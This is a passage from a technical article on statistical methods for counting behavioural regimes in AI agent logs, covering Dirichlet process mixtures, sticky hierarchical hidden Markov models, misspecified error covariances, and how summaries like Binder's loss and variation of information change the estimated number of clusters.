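An agent that has just read a file will probably read another, so an analyst who clusters 30,000 steps has less information than 30,000 independent observations would provide. A feature that drifts slowly within an episode produces stretches of nearly identical steps. A mixture model may fit each stretch with its own component, which raises the estimated number of regimes.

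A mixture fitted to single steps can also count too few regimes. An agent that alternates between editing and testing has the same share of edits and tests as one that makes ten edits and then runs ten tests, so the mixture can't distinguish these two regimes, however long the log is.

Clustering whole episodes avoids the dependence between observations, but it can move the problem inside the feature vector. Suppose the features of an episode are the share of activity spent reading in each of 64 successive stretches. The episodes may be exchangeable, yet the 64 numbers within each are correlated. Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues (2025), in *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering*, studied what happens when the kernel leaves this correlation out. Their model for a curve $y_i$ measured at $m$ points is

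$$y_i \mid z_i = k \;\sim\; N(\theta_k, C_y), \qquad \theta_k \sim N(0, C_\theta)$$

where $z_i$ is the cluster of curve $i$, $\theta_k$ is the mean curve of cluster $k$, $C_y$ is the covariance of the errors around it, and $C_\theta$ is the covariance of the mean curves themselves. Most analysts replace $C_y$ with $\sigma^2 I$, which treats the errors at different points as independent.

Suppose one disturbance, such as an unusually large code base, raises all 64 measurements of a planning episode by one standard deviation. Under independent errors, a cluster centred on the episode's own level makes the episode $e^{32}$, or about $8 \times 10^{13}$, times as likely as the planning regime does. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the measurements reflect a single deviation, and the factor is $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.6. The independent-error model counts this one deviation 64 times, which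 can easily outweigh the low prior probability of a new cluster.

Iwashige and colleagues' first theorem compares two versions of the Gibbs update for one curve. Let $P^*$ be the probability of opening a new cluster with independent errors, and $P^{\text{true}}$ the same probability with the correct covariance. For a fixed number of curves,

$$\frac{P^*(\text{new cluster})}{P^{\text{true}}(\text{new cluster})} \to \infty \quad \text{in probability as } m \to \infty$$

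The theorem requires fairly smooth curves (the smallest eigenvalues of both covariances must go to zero) and mean curves that vary enough relative to the noise. Both conditions hold for many standard noise models, with mean curves ranging from rougher than the noise to slightly smoother.

The theorem is about a ratio in one step of the sampler, not the posterior number of clusters. Its proof also shows that $P^{\text{true}}$ goes to zero, so the ratio could grow without limit while both probabilities stay small.

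The remedy is to model the correlation. A second theorem shows that the ratio tends to 1 if the assumed covariance is close enough to the true one and the number of curves grows more slowly than $e^m$. Iwashige and colleagues model the errors as a Gaussian process, whose covariance depends on how far apart two measurements are, and estimate its smoothness and range along with the clusters. Inverting the full covariance takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, so they also propose a banded version, which sets the covariance to zero for points more than $r$ positions apart and needs only about $m r^2$ operations. The theorem only needs $r$ to grow slightly faster than $\log m$, so the band can be narrow.

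They tested this on simulated sets of 80 curves, 40 from each of two clusters, measured at 8, 16, 32 or 64 points. They used five kinds of noise, one independent and four correlated, and simulated 50 data sets for each setting. With independent noise, every method found two clusters. With correlated noise, the models that assumed independence consistently and severely overestimated the number of clusters. Those with a Gaussian process or a banded covariance stayed close to two at every grid size and assigned curves to clusters almost perfectly. Doubling the noise variance from 0.05 to 0.1 made the models that assumed independence even worse.

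The independent-error model was only slightly faster than the full Gaussian process at 64 points, averaging 49.6 seconds against 52.7, because it had so many clusters to update. The banded version averaged 30.7 seconds. At 8 points the banded version was the slowest, at 19.0 seconds against about 16.5 for the others.

Iwashige and colleagues conclude that changing the prior on partitions can't make up for the wrong error model, but their experiments support this less strongly than the paper suggests. They tried two Pitman–Yor priors, one with $\theta = 1$ and $d = 0.1$ and the other with $\theta = 1.5$ and $d = 0.2$, which they describe as favouring existing clusters. With two clusters present, these priors give a new cluster a weight of 1.2 and 1.9 respectively, compared with 1 for their Dirichlet process. Both therefore make new clusters easier to open, and the experiments don't test a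 stricter prior, such as a mixture of finite mixtures. The theorem is better support, because no fixed prior weight can offset a likelihood ratio that keeps growing with $m$.

It also matters which part of the model contains the correlation. *Bayesian clustering of replicated time-course gene expression data with weak signals* (2012) put the time structure on the cluster means instead, modelling each as a random process such as Brownian motion. The inferred number of clusters and the assignments hardly changed, because the data already determine a cluster's mean well. Smoothing each regime's average course while leaving the errors independent therefore probably does not fix the problem.

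### Episodes that share a task or a user

Suppose the 1,000 episodes of the coding agent are ten runs on each of 100 bugs. Runs on the same bug resemble one another because they share a code base and tests. If the features reflect this similarity, a mixture can split one regime into several clusters that differ only in which bugs they contain. The estimated number of regimes then rises towards the number of tasks, or towards the number of users if each user phrases requests differently.

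*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in animal tracking data. If individuals differ and the model doesn't account for this, extra states absorb the differences, so BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra states less, tend to choose too many states.

Grouping can also hide regimes. If the agent loops on 2% of bugs, and always loops on those, 50 episodes from five bugs have a $0.98^5$, or 90%, chance of containing no loops, compared with 36% for 50 independent episodes. The Good–Turing estimate also fails. Loops now occur in groups of ten, so a newly discovered regime never appears as a singleton, and the estimated chance of finding another regime can be zero even when several remain undiscovered.

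The analyst could fit a separate Dirichlet process mixture to each bug. But if the base measure $H$ is continuous, two independent Dirichlet processes never share a component, so planning on one bug and planning on another would count as different regimes. The hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP) solves this by drawing the base measure of every group from a Dirichlet process too:

$$G_0 \sim \mathrm{DP}(\gamma, H), \qquad G_j \mid G_0 \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0), \qquad \theta_{ji} \sim G_j, \qquad x_{ji} \sim F(\theta_{ji})$$

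Here $j$ is the group and $i$ is the episode within it. Since $G_0$ is discrete, all groups share the same components. The weights $\beta$ of $G_0$ come from stick-breaking with parameter $\gamma$, and each group has its own weights $\pi_j \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, \beta)$. A large $\alpha$ keeps $\pi_j$ close to $\beta$, while a small $\alpha$ lets the weights differ widely between groups.

Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2009), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, explain the process as a franchise of Chinese restaurants that share a menu. Each group is a restaurant, and each dish is a regime. Customers choose tables by the usual rule with parameter $\alpha$. The first customer at a table chooses its dish, picking an existing dish with probability proportional to the number of tables already serving it across the franchise, or a new dish with probability proportional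 to $\gamma$.

With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, ten episodes on a bug occupy 2.9 tables on average, so 100 bugs occupy about 293 tables. These tables have about 6.3 different dishes between them, so the prior expected number of regimes is 6.3. It would be 7.5 for one mixture fitted to all 1,000 episodes and 293 for 100 separate mixtures.

An HDP lets each regime's frequency vary between groups, but not its parameters. If planning involves reading five files for one user and eight for another, the model may still split planning into two regimes. To prevent this, each regime's parameters must be allowed to vary between groups around a common centre. The net effect of grouping is uncertain, because visible differences between groups raise the estimated number of regimes, while having few distinct tasks in the log lowers it.

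### Hidden Markov models with an unlimited number of states

To cluster steps without discarding their order, the analyst can use a hidden Markov model (HMM). Each step $t$ has a hidden state $z_t$, which depends on the previous state, and the features depend only on the current one. The HDP-HMM removes the limit on the number of states by treating each state as a group in an HDP:

$$\pi_j \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad z_t \sim \pi_{z_{t-1}}, \qquad x_t \sim F(\theta_{z_t})$$

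The vector $\pi_j$ now holds the probabilities of moving from state $j$ to each state, including $j$ itself. Sharing $\beta$ makes it likely that different states lead to the same small set of successors.

This prior inflates the count because it doesn't favour staying in the same state. On average, $\pi_{jk}$ equals $\beta_k$ whatever the current state. If planning steps come in two slightly different kinds, the model can give each kind its own state and switch rapidly between them with little penalty. Fox and colleagues found such redundant states in simulated data. They remark that the redundancy is a problem for someone who needs the number of states, though not necessarily for someone who only wants to average over models.

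Their *sticky* HDP-HMM adds an amount $\kappa$ to the self-transition:

$$\pi_j \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha\beta + \kappa\delta_j), \qquad E[\pi_{jj} \mid \beta] = \frac{\alpha\beta_j + \kappa}{\alpha + \kappa}$$

The first expression is shorthand for a Dirichlet process with concentration $\alpha + \kappa$ and base measure $(\alpha\beta + \kappa\delta_j)/(\alpha + \kappa)$, where $\delta_j$ puts all its mass on state $j$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives the HDP-HMM again.

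Fox and colleagues compared the models on recordings of 21 meetings. The task was to work out who spoke when without knowing how many speakers there were, usually four to six. The error rate is roughly the percentage of time labelled with the wrong speaker.

| Model | Kernel for one state or cluster | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture, order ignored | one normal | 72.67% |
| HDP-HMM | one normal | 36.89% |
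| Sticky HDP-HMM | one normal | 34.97% |
| HDP-HMM | mixture of normals | 23.91% |
| Sticky HDP-HMM | mixture of normals | 17.84% |

With the same kernel, the model that used the order had about half the error. Part of the first model's error came from splitting speakers into several clusters. When Fox and colleagues used the true labels to merge those clusters, the error fell from 72.67% to 54.19%. The choice of kernel also mattered more than $\kappa$ did, which fits the theorems about misspecification. The sticky model's error includes a longer run on one difficult meeting; without that run, it was 19.01%. Error rates are only indirect evidence about the inferred number of speakers.

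### How stickiness changes the count

The sticky model replaces one assumption about the number of states with another, because $\kappa$ affects the prior on that number. Let $\rho = \kappa/(\alpha + \kappa)$ be the share of the prior that goes to staying in the current state. If $\alpha + \kappa$ is large, each $\pi_j$ is close to its mean, so at each step the chain stays in its current state with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draws its next state from $\beta$. Only draws from $\beta$ can produce a new state. The expected numbers of states for one sequence of 30,000 steps with $\gamma = 1$ are as follows.

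| $\rho$ | Draws from $\beta$ | Expected number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10.9 |
| 0.9 | about 3,000 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | about 300 | 6.3 |

The effect is strongest on brief states. In the Gibbs update that *Large-Scale Characterization and Segmentation of Internet Path Delays with Infinite HMMs* (2019) uses for the sticky model, $\alpha + \kappa$ appears in the denominator of the weight for a new state. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta_j = 0.4$, unused states have a total weight of 0.1, and state $j$ has 100 recorded transitions, 95 of them to itself. Without evidence from the features, the odds of assigning a single step in the middle of a run of $j$ to a new state rather than to $j$ are about 1 to 2,250 at $\kappa = 0$ and about 1 to 174,000 at $\kappa = 49$. A real regime that lasts one step at a time, such as an occasional destructive command, therefore needs correspondingly stronger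 evidence from the features.

A high $\kappa$ can therefore merge regimes that alternate quickly. Fox and colleagues reduce this risk by learning $\rho$ from the data. They simulated four states, each with only a 0.4 probability of self-transition. The sticky model inferred a suitably low $\rho$ and recovered the states about as quickly as the original model, though with more variation between runs. That test used a fairly weak prior on $\rho$, whereas for the meetings they used a Beta(500, 5) prior, which has a mean of 0.99 and makes rapid switching much less probable.

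Stickiness can also raise the estimated number of regimes through its effect on the sampler. If a regime occurs early in the log and again much later, the sampler may give the two stretches different states. A sampler that updates one time step at a time can then merge them only by breaking up a long run, which a high $\kappa$ makes very improbable. Fox and colleagues avoid most of this problem by redrawing the whole sequence of states at once, but on one meeting their sampler was still mixing badly after 10,000 sweeps.

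Redrawing the whole sequence requires a finite limit on the number of states, which the analyst chooses. Fox and colleagues set it at 15 for the meetings, well above the number of speakers, and the sampler never came close to using all 15. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) instead bases the limit on the number of states at which an ordinary HMM starts to perform worse during tuning. A low limit set this way partly determines the estimated number of states before the sticky model is fitted.

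*The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2024) explains that $\alpha + \kappa$ controls both how similar the rows of transition probabilities are and how tightly the prior is concentrated around its expected level of persistence. An analyst setting the prior therefore can't loosen one without loosening the other. A "disentangled" version separates them by giving the self-transition probability its own beta prior.

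### How long a regime lasts

Every HMM, sticky or not, assumes that state durations follow a geometric distribution. If a state continues with probability $p$, it lasts $d$ steps with probability $p^{d-1}(1-p)$, so the most probable duration is one step, even when the average is 50. This fits poorly if planning nearly always takes about ten steps, and redundant states can improve the fit. For example, two identical planning states in series make very short plans unlikely. Pohle and colleagues include this case among their examples of extra states compensating for structure that the model leaves out.

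A hidden semi-Markov model draws the duration explicitly:

$$z_s \sim \bar{\pi}_{z_{s-1}}, \qquad D_s \sim g(\omega_{z_s})$$

Here $s$ counts visits to states rather than steps, $\bar{\pi}_j$ is $\pi_j$ with the self-transition removed and the other probabilities rescaled, and $g$ is a family of duration distributions such as the Poisson. The model draws $D_s$, then produces that many steps from state $z_s$. With an HDP prior on the transitions, this becomes the HDP-HSMM. *Automatic Identification of Driving Maneuver Patterns using a Robust Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) adopts this model but warns that the known inconsistency of Dirichlet process mixtures makes the inferred number of states doubtful too.

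Modelling durations better removes one reason for extra states, but it doesn't determine how many states there are. *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) fitted models with two, three and five states to data generated by a three-state model. The three-state and five-state models predicted new observations equally well, and the five-state model rarely visited two of its states. The analyst still has to decide whether to count such states, as with very small clusters in a mixture.

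### Regimes that change during a deployment

Developers update deployed agents, some agents keep notes from earlier episodes, and new users bring new tasks. The effect on the estimated number of regimes depends on what changes.

If only the proportions of the regimes change over time, the pooled log is still a mixture of the same components, with averaged weights. Suppose the coding agent never loops in its first 500 episodes and loops in 4% of the next 500. An ordinary mixture model can find the looping regime and give it a weight of 2%, so the estimated number of regimes is unaffected. But the model would predict a 2% chance that the next episode is a loop, when the true chance is 4%.

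If the content of a regime changes over time, the estimated number of regimes tends to rise. When an agent gradually learns to read more files before editing, its planning regime moves through feature space, and with enough data a static mixture will fit several components along the path. An abrupt update that alters three regimes can produce six clusters. Six can be the right count for the whole log, which contains the behaviour of two policies, but it is too high for the agent now in use.

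New users can raise the estimated number of regimes without any change in the policy, by bringing tasks that trigger a regime it already had. We can't distinguish this from learning using the log alone, but running the new tasks on the old version of the policy would show which one happened.

*Dependent Dirichlet processes* let the mixture vary with time. One construction lets components die and new ones appear between periods:

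$$G_{t+1} = c\, S_q(G_t) + (1-c)\, N_t, \qquad N_t \sim \mathrm{DP}((1-q)\alpha, H), \qquad c \sim \mathrm{Beta}(q\alpha, (1-q)\alpha)$$

$S_q$ keeps each component with probability $q$ and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, while $N_t$ supplies new components. If $G_t$ is a Dirichlet process with parameters $\alpha$ and $H$, then so is $G_{t+1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 episodes per period, the expected number of clusters is therefore 7.5 in every period. But with $q = 0.9$, new components add about 0.75 clusters per period, so ten periods together contain at least 14 distinct clusters on average. Under a static Dirichlet process, the expected number for the same 10,000 episodes is 9.8. An analyst using a model that changes over time has to specify whether the number of clusters refers to one period or to the whole deployment.

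*Bayesian nonparametric temporal dynamic clustering via autoregressive Dirichlet priors* (2019) instead makes each period's distribution depend on the one before. A single parameter sets the strength of this dependence, from complete independence to an identical distribution in every period. The number of clusters and their membership can change from period to period.

The distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process takes a more local approach. Each episode links to one earlier episode or to itself:

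$$P(i \text{ links to } j) \propto f(d_{ij}) \;\text{ for } j < i, \qquad P(i \text{ links to itself}) \propto \alpha$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the time between the two episodes and $f$ decreases with distance. A cluster is a set of episodes connected by links. If $f$ is 1 at every distance, this is the ordinary restaurant process. Suppose instead that $f$ is 1 for the previous 50 episodes and 0 beyond them. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of clusters is then 23 at 1,000 episodes and about 200 at 10,000, compared with 7.5 and 9.8. A regime that returns after 50 episodes of absence has to open a new cluster. This suits someone looking for outbreaks of a behaviour, but it is a bad way to count different behaviours.

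Hidden Markov models do not automatically handle these changes. Das and Schlüter (2025), in *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support*, chose the disentangled sticky model for electricity prices because new market conditions can emerge. That model allows a new state to appear at any time but keeps the transition probabilities constant. *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* relaxes this constraint by using logistic regression to make the probability of staying in a state depend on the current observation. The chance that a coding agent continues to loop could then depend on whether the last test failed.

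When correlation, grouping and change occur together, as they often do in deployment, none of these results determines their net effect on the count.

### What is proved about the number of hidden states

Persistence between steps is a problem for a mixture, but it also contains information, which a mixture can't use, about the number of states. Lehéricy (2016), in *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models*, proved that two estimators converge to the true number of states as the data accumulate, without assuming an upper limit on that number or a particular shape for the states' distributions. For ordinary mixtures, by contrast, a slightly wrong kernel was enough to make the estimated number of components diverge.

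One of the two estimators uses pairs of consecutive observations. Divide the feature space into bins, and let $M_{ab}$ be the probability that one step falls in bin $a$ and the next in bin $b$. In an HMM with $K$ states,

$$M_{ab} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_j\, \pi_{jk}\, f_j(a)\, f_k(b)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the long-run share of state $j$ and $f_j(a)$ is the probability that it produces an observation in bin $a$. The rank of this matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed $K$. It equals $K$ if every state recurs, the transition matrix has full rank and no state's distribution over the bins is a weighted sum of the others. The formula for the kernel never enters.

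The information in the pairs comes entirely from the dependence between steps. If two states each persist with probability $p$, the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix is $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$ the eigenvalue is 0 and the steps are independent, so $M$ has rank 1 and the pairs contain no information about the second state. With real data, noise in the estimated matrix can hide a small eigenvalue well before it reaches zero.

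The result also relies on the observations being independent given the hidden states, so correlation within a regime can inflate the count of hidden states, just as it inflates the count of clusters. Suppose a policy has one regime, in which a normally distributed feature has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive steps. The matrix's rank then grows without limit as the bins become finer, and its successive components have strengths 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. As more data reduce the noise, the estimator detects more of these components and reports more states.

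Bayesian results need stronger assumptions. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, point out a difficulty that ordinary mixtures don't have. If the data come from one state, a two-state model with a tiny switching probability can use its second state to fit a single unusual stretch of the log. The likelihood ratio between the two-state and one-state models then has no upper bound. This is one reason the theory of BIC is harder for HMMs, and Pohle and colleagues note that BIC's consistency is not fully established for them.

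Gassiat and Rousseau propose fitting a model with $k$ states, where $k$ is at least the true number. In each posterior sample, they then drop states whose long-run share is below a cutoff $u_n$ and merge states whose parameters have a squared distance below a cutoff $v_n$. The posterior for the number of remaining states concentrates on the true number, provided that every true transition has positive probability and the prior gives little weight to chains that almost never switch states.

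With a Dirichlet prior on each row of the transition matrix, the last condition requires the prior's parameters to sum to more than $k(k - 1 + d)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters per state. For five states with eight unknown means each, the sum must exceed 60. If the Dirichlet parameters are equal, each is above 12, and the prior mean probability that a state persists is only 0.2. A long log would outweigh this prior, but the prior is nearly the opposite of a sticky one. The theorem also assumes the same prior for every row and a finite $k$, so it covers neither the sticky prior nor the HDP.

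The cutoffs are also coarse. Under another prior that the theorem allows, the product $u_n v_n$ must shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}(\log n)^{3/2}$, which is 0.19 at 30,000 steps and still 0.05 at a million. The theorem does not specify the constants, so these values are not actual cutoffs, but they suggest that the guarantee may cover a regime with a 2% share only when the log is very long.

Instead of merging similar states afterwards, an analyst can use a repulsive prior like those for mixtures. Rotous, Diana and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*, observe that HMMs with a variable number of states tend to produce many similar ones. Their prior applies a fixed penalty $a$ for each pair of states closer than a threshold, and they set $a = e^{-n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the smallest acceptable number of observations in a state. If $n^*$ is 50, or 5%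 of 1,000 observations, the penalty is $e^{-50}$. A state made up of 20 loops would then stay separate from a nearby state only if each loop supplied an extra factor of about 12 in favour of the split. The analyst's choice of minimum size therefore affects how much evidence is needed to identify a rare regime.

States that are close together are hard to identify even when the model has the right number of them. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) analyses many independent sequences of fixed length, roughly the form of an agent's episodes, and assumes normal kernels with a known common covariance. If four states form two well-separated pairs, halving the distance within each pair multiplies the paper's bound on the error in the states' centres by 4. If all four are close together, halving the distances between them multiplies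 it by 64. The bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes, so returning it to its previous value takes 16 times as many episodes in the first case and 4,096 times as many in the second.

When the fitted model has too many states, the error bound for the centres shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, and several fitted states can represent one true state. The transition probabilities of those fitted states may then not be uniquely determined, although Pham and colleagues can still bound the error for the group as a whole. If a sticky HDP-HMM fit shows an agent moving from "planning 1" to "planning 2" and only then to editing, that route may be an artefact of splitting one planning state in two, even when the combined rate of moving from planning to editing is accurate.

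## Simulations in which the true number is known

The theorems do not establish how large the errors are for a log of 500 or 10,000 episodes. Researchers can measure these errors in a simulation because they choose the true number of components.

Many published analyses count the clusters in one representative partition instead of reporting the histogram of $K_n$. The method used to choose that partition can change the count more than the choice of prior does, so a useful simulation has to test that method too.

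### From thousands of partitions to one clustering

Most methods start from the *co-clustering matrix*. For each pair of episodes, it holds the share of the $M$ saved partitions that put both in the same cluster:

$$P_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[z_i^{(m)} = z_j^{(m)}\right]$$

Here $z_i^{(m)}$ is the label of episode $i$ in saved partition $m$. Renumbering the clusters leaves the matrix unchanged.

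The *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) sample is the saved partition with the highest posterior probability, so finding it doesn't require this matrix. Choosing it penalises every wrong partition equally, whether the partition misplaces one episode or gets every cluster wrong. The most probable partition can also be atypical. Balocchi and Wade (2025), in *Beyond point estimation*, fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to 600 simulated points. The MAP partition had one cluster, and the next 600 most probable partitions each split off a single point, but the posterior median of $K_n$ was seven.

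*Binder's loss* counts the pairs of episodes on which two clusterings disagree:

$$L_B(z, \hat z) = \sum_{i<j} \Big( l_1 \mathbf{1}[z_i = z_j,\ \hat z_i \ne \hat z_j] + l_2 \mathbf{1}[z_i \ne z_j,\ \hat z_i = \hat z_j] \Big)$$

Binder's loss adds $l_1$ for each pair that belongs together but is separated in the reported clustering $\hat z$, and $l_2$ for each pair that is joined but doesn't belong together. Since $z$ is unknown, the analyst minimises the average loss over the posterior. With the usual $l_1 = l_2 = 1$, an episode should join a cluster only if its average $P_{ij}$ with the members exceeds 1/2. An episode on the border of three regimes may not reach 1/2 with any of them, and the average loss is then lower if it gets a cluster of its own, even if no saved partition gave it one. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) notes that unequal penalties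 can control this tendency. For example, $l_1 = 3$ and $l_2 = 1$ lower the threshold to 1/4.

The *variation of information* measures disagreement in bits:

$$\mathrm{VI}(z, \hat z) = H(z) + H(\hat z) - 2 I(z, \hat z), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_k}{N}$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about which cluster a random episode belongs to, and the mutual information $I$ is how much that uncertainty falls when we learn the episode's cluster in the other clustering. The loss therefore penalises the uncertainty that remains about an episode's cluster in one clustering once we know its cluster in the other, summed over both directions.

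Relative to large splits, the variation of information penalises stray singletons more heavily than Binder's loss does. Suppose the reported clustering wrongly splits the coding agent's 600 planning episodes. Binder's loss is 599 pairs if one episode is split off and 90,000 pairs if the cluster is cut in half, a ratio of 150. The variation of information for the same two errors is 0.011 and 0.6 bits, a ratio of 56.

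Many analysts instead minimise a lower bound on the expected variation of information, because it can be computed from the co-clustering matrix alone. Minimising the bound can give a different partition from minimising the exact expectation. Suppose the agent's 20 loops always stay together, and share a cluster with the 380 quick-editing episodes in a fraction $p$ of the saved partitions. Binder's loss and the exact variation of information merge the two groups when $p$ exceeds 1/2, but the lower bound merges them when $p$ exceeds about 1/4. It can therefore miss a regime that was separate in nearly three quarters of the saved partitions.

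There are too many possible clusterings to evaluate the loss on all of them, so the analyst also chooses which ones to compare. One option is to consider only the saved partitions. Another is hierarchical clustering, which treats $1 - P_{ij}$ as a distance and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, producing one candidate for each number of clusters. Average linkage defines the distance between two groups as the mean distance between their members, and complete linkage uses the largest.

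### Four normal components

Chaumeny and colleagues tested these summaries on data from four two-dimensional normal components with weights 0.44, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01. The three large components overlap. The rare one accounts for about 5 of 500 observations, or 100 of 10,000. It is easy to recognise because its centre is about seven units from the nearest other centre and its standard deviation is 0.3.

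They generated 50 data sets of each size and fitted two models to each data set. One was a Dirichlet process mixture with an exponential prior of mean 1 on $\alpha$, and the other was a mixture of finite mixtures. Both models allowed each component any covariance matrix, so the kernel was correctly specified. They also fitted a more flexible version of each model, with extra priors on the component parameters. Each fit used four chains of 2,000 sweeps and kept 3,800 partitions.

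At 500 observations, the posteriors for the number of components were mostly concentrated on four. The Dirichlet process mixture and the extra priors gave somewhat more probability to higher numbers. Even in this easy case, some summaries of the mixture of finite mixtures vastly overestimated the number of clusters.

At 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to overestimate the number of clusters modestly. Chaumeny and colleagues applied the summaries to a more flexible version of this mixture, for which the most probable number was above four in some data sets. Minimising the lower-bound form of the variation of information over hierarchical clusterings still gave four clusters in all 50 data sets. Searching only the saved partitions gave too many, because those partitions already contained the extra clusters. In one example, a summary based on the adjusted Rand index,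 a chance-corrected measure of pairwise agreement, gave 161 clusters with average linkage.

Chaumeny and colleagues explain that the summary can be right when the posterior it summarises is wrong because the extra clusters are small and contain different observations in different samples. Suppose every saved partition of 10,000 observations has one spurious singleton, a different observation each time. $K_n$ is then always one too high, but two observations from the same component still share a cluster in about 99.98% of the partitions, so the summary keeps them together. This fits Ascolani's result that the combined share of the surplus clusters shrinks towards zero. The rare component survives in the summary because its observations stay together and apart from the rest.

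The 161 clusters have a different cause. Under both models, Binder's loss and the adjusted Rand index tend to create small clusters where components overlap. Chaumeny and colleagues also remark that newer search methods, which find clusterings with a lower loss, seem to make the estimated number worse, so better optimisation may not help with these losses.

### The wrong covariance shape

Chaumeny and colleagues next fitted models with diagonal covariance matrices, which assume that the features are independent within each component. Many analysts make this assumption because it speeds up computation, but it is false for one of the four components here, in which the two features are correlated. With 10,000 observations, the variation of information gave seven clusters in most data sets under either prior.

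In one example with the mixture of finite mixtures, four fitted components together covered the single correlated component, which explains the estimate of seven. These four were large, unlike the spurious singletons, so the summary kept them. The model's posterior was also narrow, typically concentrated on a single number of components, but that number differed between data sets.

Chaumeny and colleagues conjecture that a misspecified mixture mostly splits true clusters rather than mixing them, which would leave the results fairly interpretable. Their evidence comes from a kernel that was too restrictive in one way. They did not generate data from a different family of distributions, such as skewed or heavy-tailed ones.

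They also tried the mouse-cell data that Cai and colleagues had used to illustrate misspecification. The seven known cell types served as the true clusters of the 3,005 cells, and the models used the ten genes whose measurements varied most.

| Way of getting the number | Full covariance, finite mixtures | Full covariance, Dirichlet process | Diagonal covariance, finite mixtures | Diagonal covariance, Dirichlet process |
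|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable number in the posterior | 8 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Variation of information, average linkage | 9 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Variation of information, saved partitions | 9 | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| Binder's loss, saved partitions | 9 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Binder's loss, average linkage | 30 | 36 | 59 | 55 |

Changing the prior moved the most probable number by at most two, while changing the covariance shape moved it by eight or ten. With average linkage, replacing the variation of information with Binder's loss added 21 to 45 clusters. An analyst who has time to check only some of these choices should start with the kernel and the summary. Chaumeny and colleagues still recommend the mixture of finite mixtures because it is consistent and its samplers are equally efficient.

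The assignments matched the known cell types poorly. Every entry scored between 0.33 and 0.38 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected by chance. For the Dirichlet process mixture with full covariance, the 36-cluster and 8-cluster summaries both scored 0.38. The index mostly reflects the large clusters, so it can't confirm that the number of clusters is right.

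### When regimes overlap

The variation of information has a good reputation because of simulations like these. *Species Sensitivity Distribution revisited* (2026), for instance, uses it because Binder's loss tends to overestimate the number of clusters, while the variation of information seems to recover the true number. But a loss that removes small spurious clusters can also merge real clusters.

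Balocchi and Wade drew 600 points from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1.1 and 1.1, so the density barely has two peaks. They fitted a Dirichlet process mixture with $\alpha = 1$ and again with $\alpha = 2/\log n$, which is about 0.31 for $n = 600$.

| Way of getting the number (truth: 2) | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha \approx 0.31$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior median of $K_n$ | 7 | 4 |
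| MAP | 1 | 1 |
| Variation of information | 1 | 1 |
| Lower bound of the variation of information | 2 | 2 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 4 | 2 |
| Binder's loss | 59 | 2 |

Different summaries of the same posterior can therefore give answers from 1 to 59. The lower-bound summary happens to be right here, although it merged the most on the coding agent's loops. Lowering $\alpha$ fully corrected the estimate from Binder's loss but did not help the two summaries that found only one cluster.

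A single clustering can't represent this posterior, which is part of the difficulty. When Balocchi and Wade summarised it with two weighted clusterings, one had a single cluster and the other had the two intended clusters, and each had a weight of about 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$. They found a similar problem in two dimensions with four components centred at $(\pm 1.25, \pm 1.25)$, where the clustering chosen using the variation of information merged three of the four. Across 16 levels of separation between components, the posterior was most spread out when the separation was moderate. It was less uncertain when the components overlapped heavily, presumably because the model then settles on too few clusters.

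The choice of loss also matters for real data. For one posterior in *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025), the variation of information gave three clusters and Binder's loss gave five.

### When the data say little

Chaumeny and colleagues' comparison shows that two reasonable priors can give similar answers when the data are informative. Lee simulated less informative data, with 100 noisy measurements per data set from 5, 10 or 30 components. At the highest noise level, a Dirichlet process mixture with a gamma prior on $\alpha$ (shape 1, rate 1) gave a posterior mean of about 1.5 clusters in all three cases. With 10 or 30 components, none of the 95% posterior intervals contained the true number.

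The estimated number of clusters depended strongly on the prior on $\alpha$. With ten true components, raising the prior expected number of clusters from 5 to 20 raised the posterior mean from 1.51 to 15.03. When the true number was 30 and the prior expectation was also 30, the posterior mean was about 25, but it was this close because the true number had been built into the prior. Estimates of the individual values behind the measurements barely changed between priors, so good predictions would not have revealed this sensitivity.

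Less familiar priors can change the estimated number even when the kernel and base measure stay the same. *Markov Stick-breaking Processes* (2026) compared 12 stick-breaking priors on simulated normal mixtures. Under several of them, the most probable number ranged from 6 to 9, while three put all their posterior probability above 9. The small difference between the Dirichlet process and the mixture of finite mixtures in the mouse-cell data therefore doesn't show that the choice of prior is unimportant.

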